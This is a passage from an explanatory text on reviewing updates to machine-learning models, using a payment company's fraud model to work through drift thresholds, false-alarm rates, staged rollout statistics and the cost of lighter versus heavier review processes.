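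A drift threshold starts a review when performance falls rather than on a fixed date. Many organisations have drift alerts, but these do little if nobody has to respond. A stronger rule would name a person who must decide within a few days whether to update, restrict or keep the model. That person would also have to record the reason, so that even keeping the model is a decision others can later question.

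The threshold has to be strict enough that false alarms don't exhaust people. If the bank checks all 300 models weekly and each check has a 1-in-20 chance of a false alarm, it will get about 780 false alarms a year. Requiring two bad weeks in a row cuts this to about 39 if the weeks are independent, but delays the response to real drift by a week.

Reviewers should compare each update with both the current model and a fixed baseline, which guards against bio-creep. But drift can make the baseline comparison misleading. Suppose the payment company originally approved a model that caught 80% of fraud. Criminals have since changed their methods, and the current model catches 70%. A candidate that catches 76% falls short of the original figure, but rejecting it would leave the 70% model in place. The company should instead run the original model on the same recent payments. If the original would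 now catch only 65%, the candidate beats both models. If the law or a contract requires at least 80%, both the candidate and the current model fall short, and the company needs to restrict their use or find another way to catch fraud.

### The fraud model under a combined design

The payment company could combine several of these designs. Its committee would still review new kinds of model and new sources of data, but routine retraining would need only automated tests and a colleague's approval. The same attack might then unfold as follows:

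| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The gang starts testing stolen cards |
| 35 | Missed fraud crosses the drift threshold, and the head of fraud decides to retrain |
| 36 | An analyst adds an emergency rule against small purchases from new accounts. A colleague checks it, and it expires on day 80 unless someone renews it |
| 45 | The retrained model is ready. It uses the same inputs as before, so it takes the light route |
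| 46 | The model passes the tests and a colleague approves it. The committee receives a notice, and a staged rollout begins |
| 62 | The new model scores 95% of payments. The old one keeps the other 5% for comparison |

Under the monthly committee, the new model took over on day 96. Under the combined design, it takes over 34 days sooner, only one day later than with no committee. Building, testing, approval and rollout now take 27 days, so the company can retrain every month without one update blocking the next.

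If the team had also wanted to add customers' postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, the candidate would have gone to the committee. The team would therefore have had a good reason to release the retrained model alone and submit the postcodes separately.

Staff can catch some faults quickly during the rollout. Suppose the company handles a million payments a day and blocks 0.2% of them. If a faulty model blocks 0.3%, the company needs about 39,000 payments per version to notice, and a release to 5% of payments provides 50,000 a day. Staff can then restore the old model at once, while the emergency rule still protects it from the gang.

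A model that misses more fraud is much harder to detect. If an update misses 25% of fraud instead of 20%, as in the earlier example, this rollout needs about 11 days of payments to reveal the difference, plus at least a month for disputes. By then the new model would have missed nearly 2,000 extra frauds.

The earlier cost model gives a rough idea of whether the design is worthwhile. Suppose the lighter process costs the team $5,000 per update, adds a fifth of a week of delay and catches 70% of bad updates.

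| Harm from a bad update | Light review: net risk | Heavy review: net risk | Combined design: net risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

The combined design has the lowest net risk in both cases, but this depends on the assumption that it catches 70% of bad updates. If it catches less than about 62%, light review has a lower net risk when a bad update does harm of 100, and heavy review has a lower net risk when the harm is 1,000.

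The company could estimate the true figure by secretly submitting faulty candidates and counting how many the process stops before release. It would need to submit many of them. If the process stopped 14 out of 20, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If it stopped 140 out of 200, the range would narrow to 63% to 76%, just enough to put the true figure above 62%.
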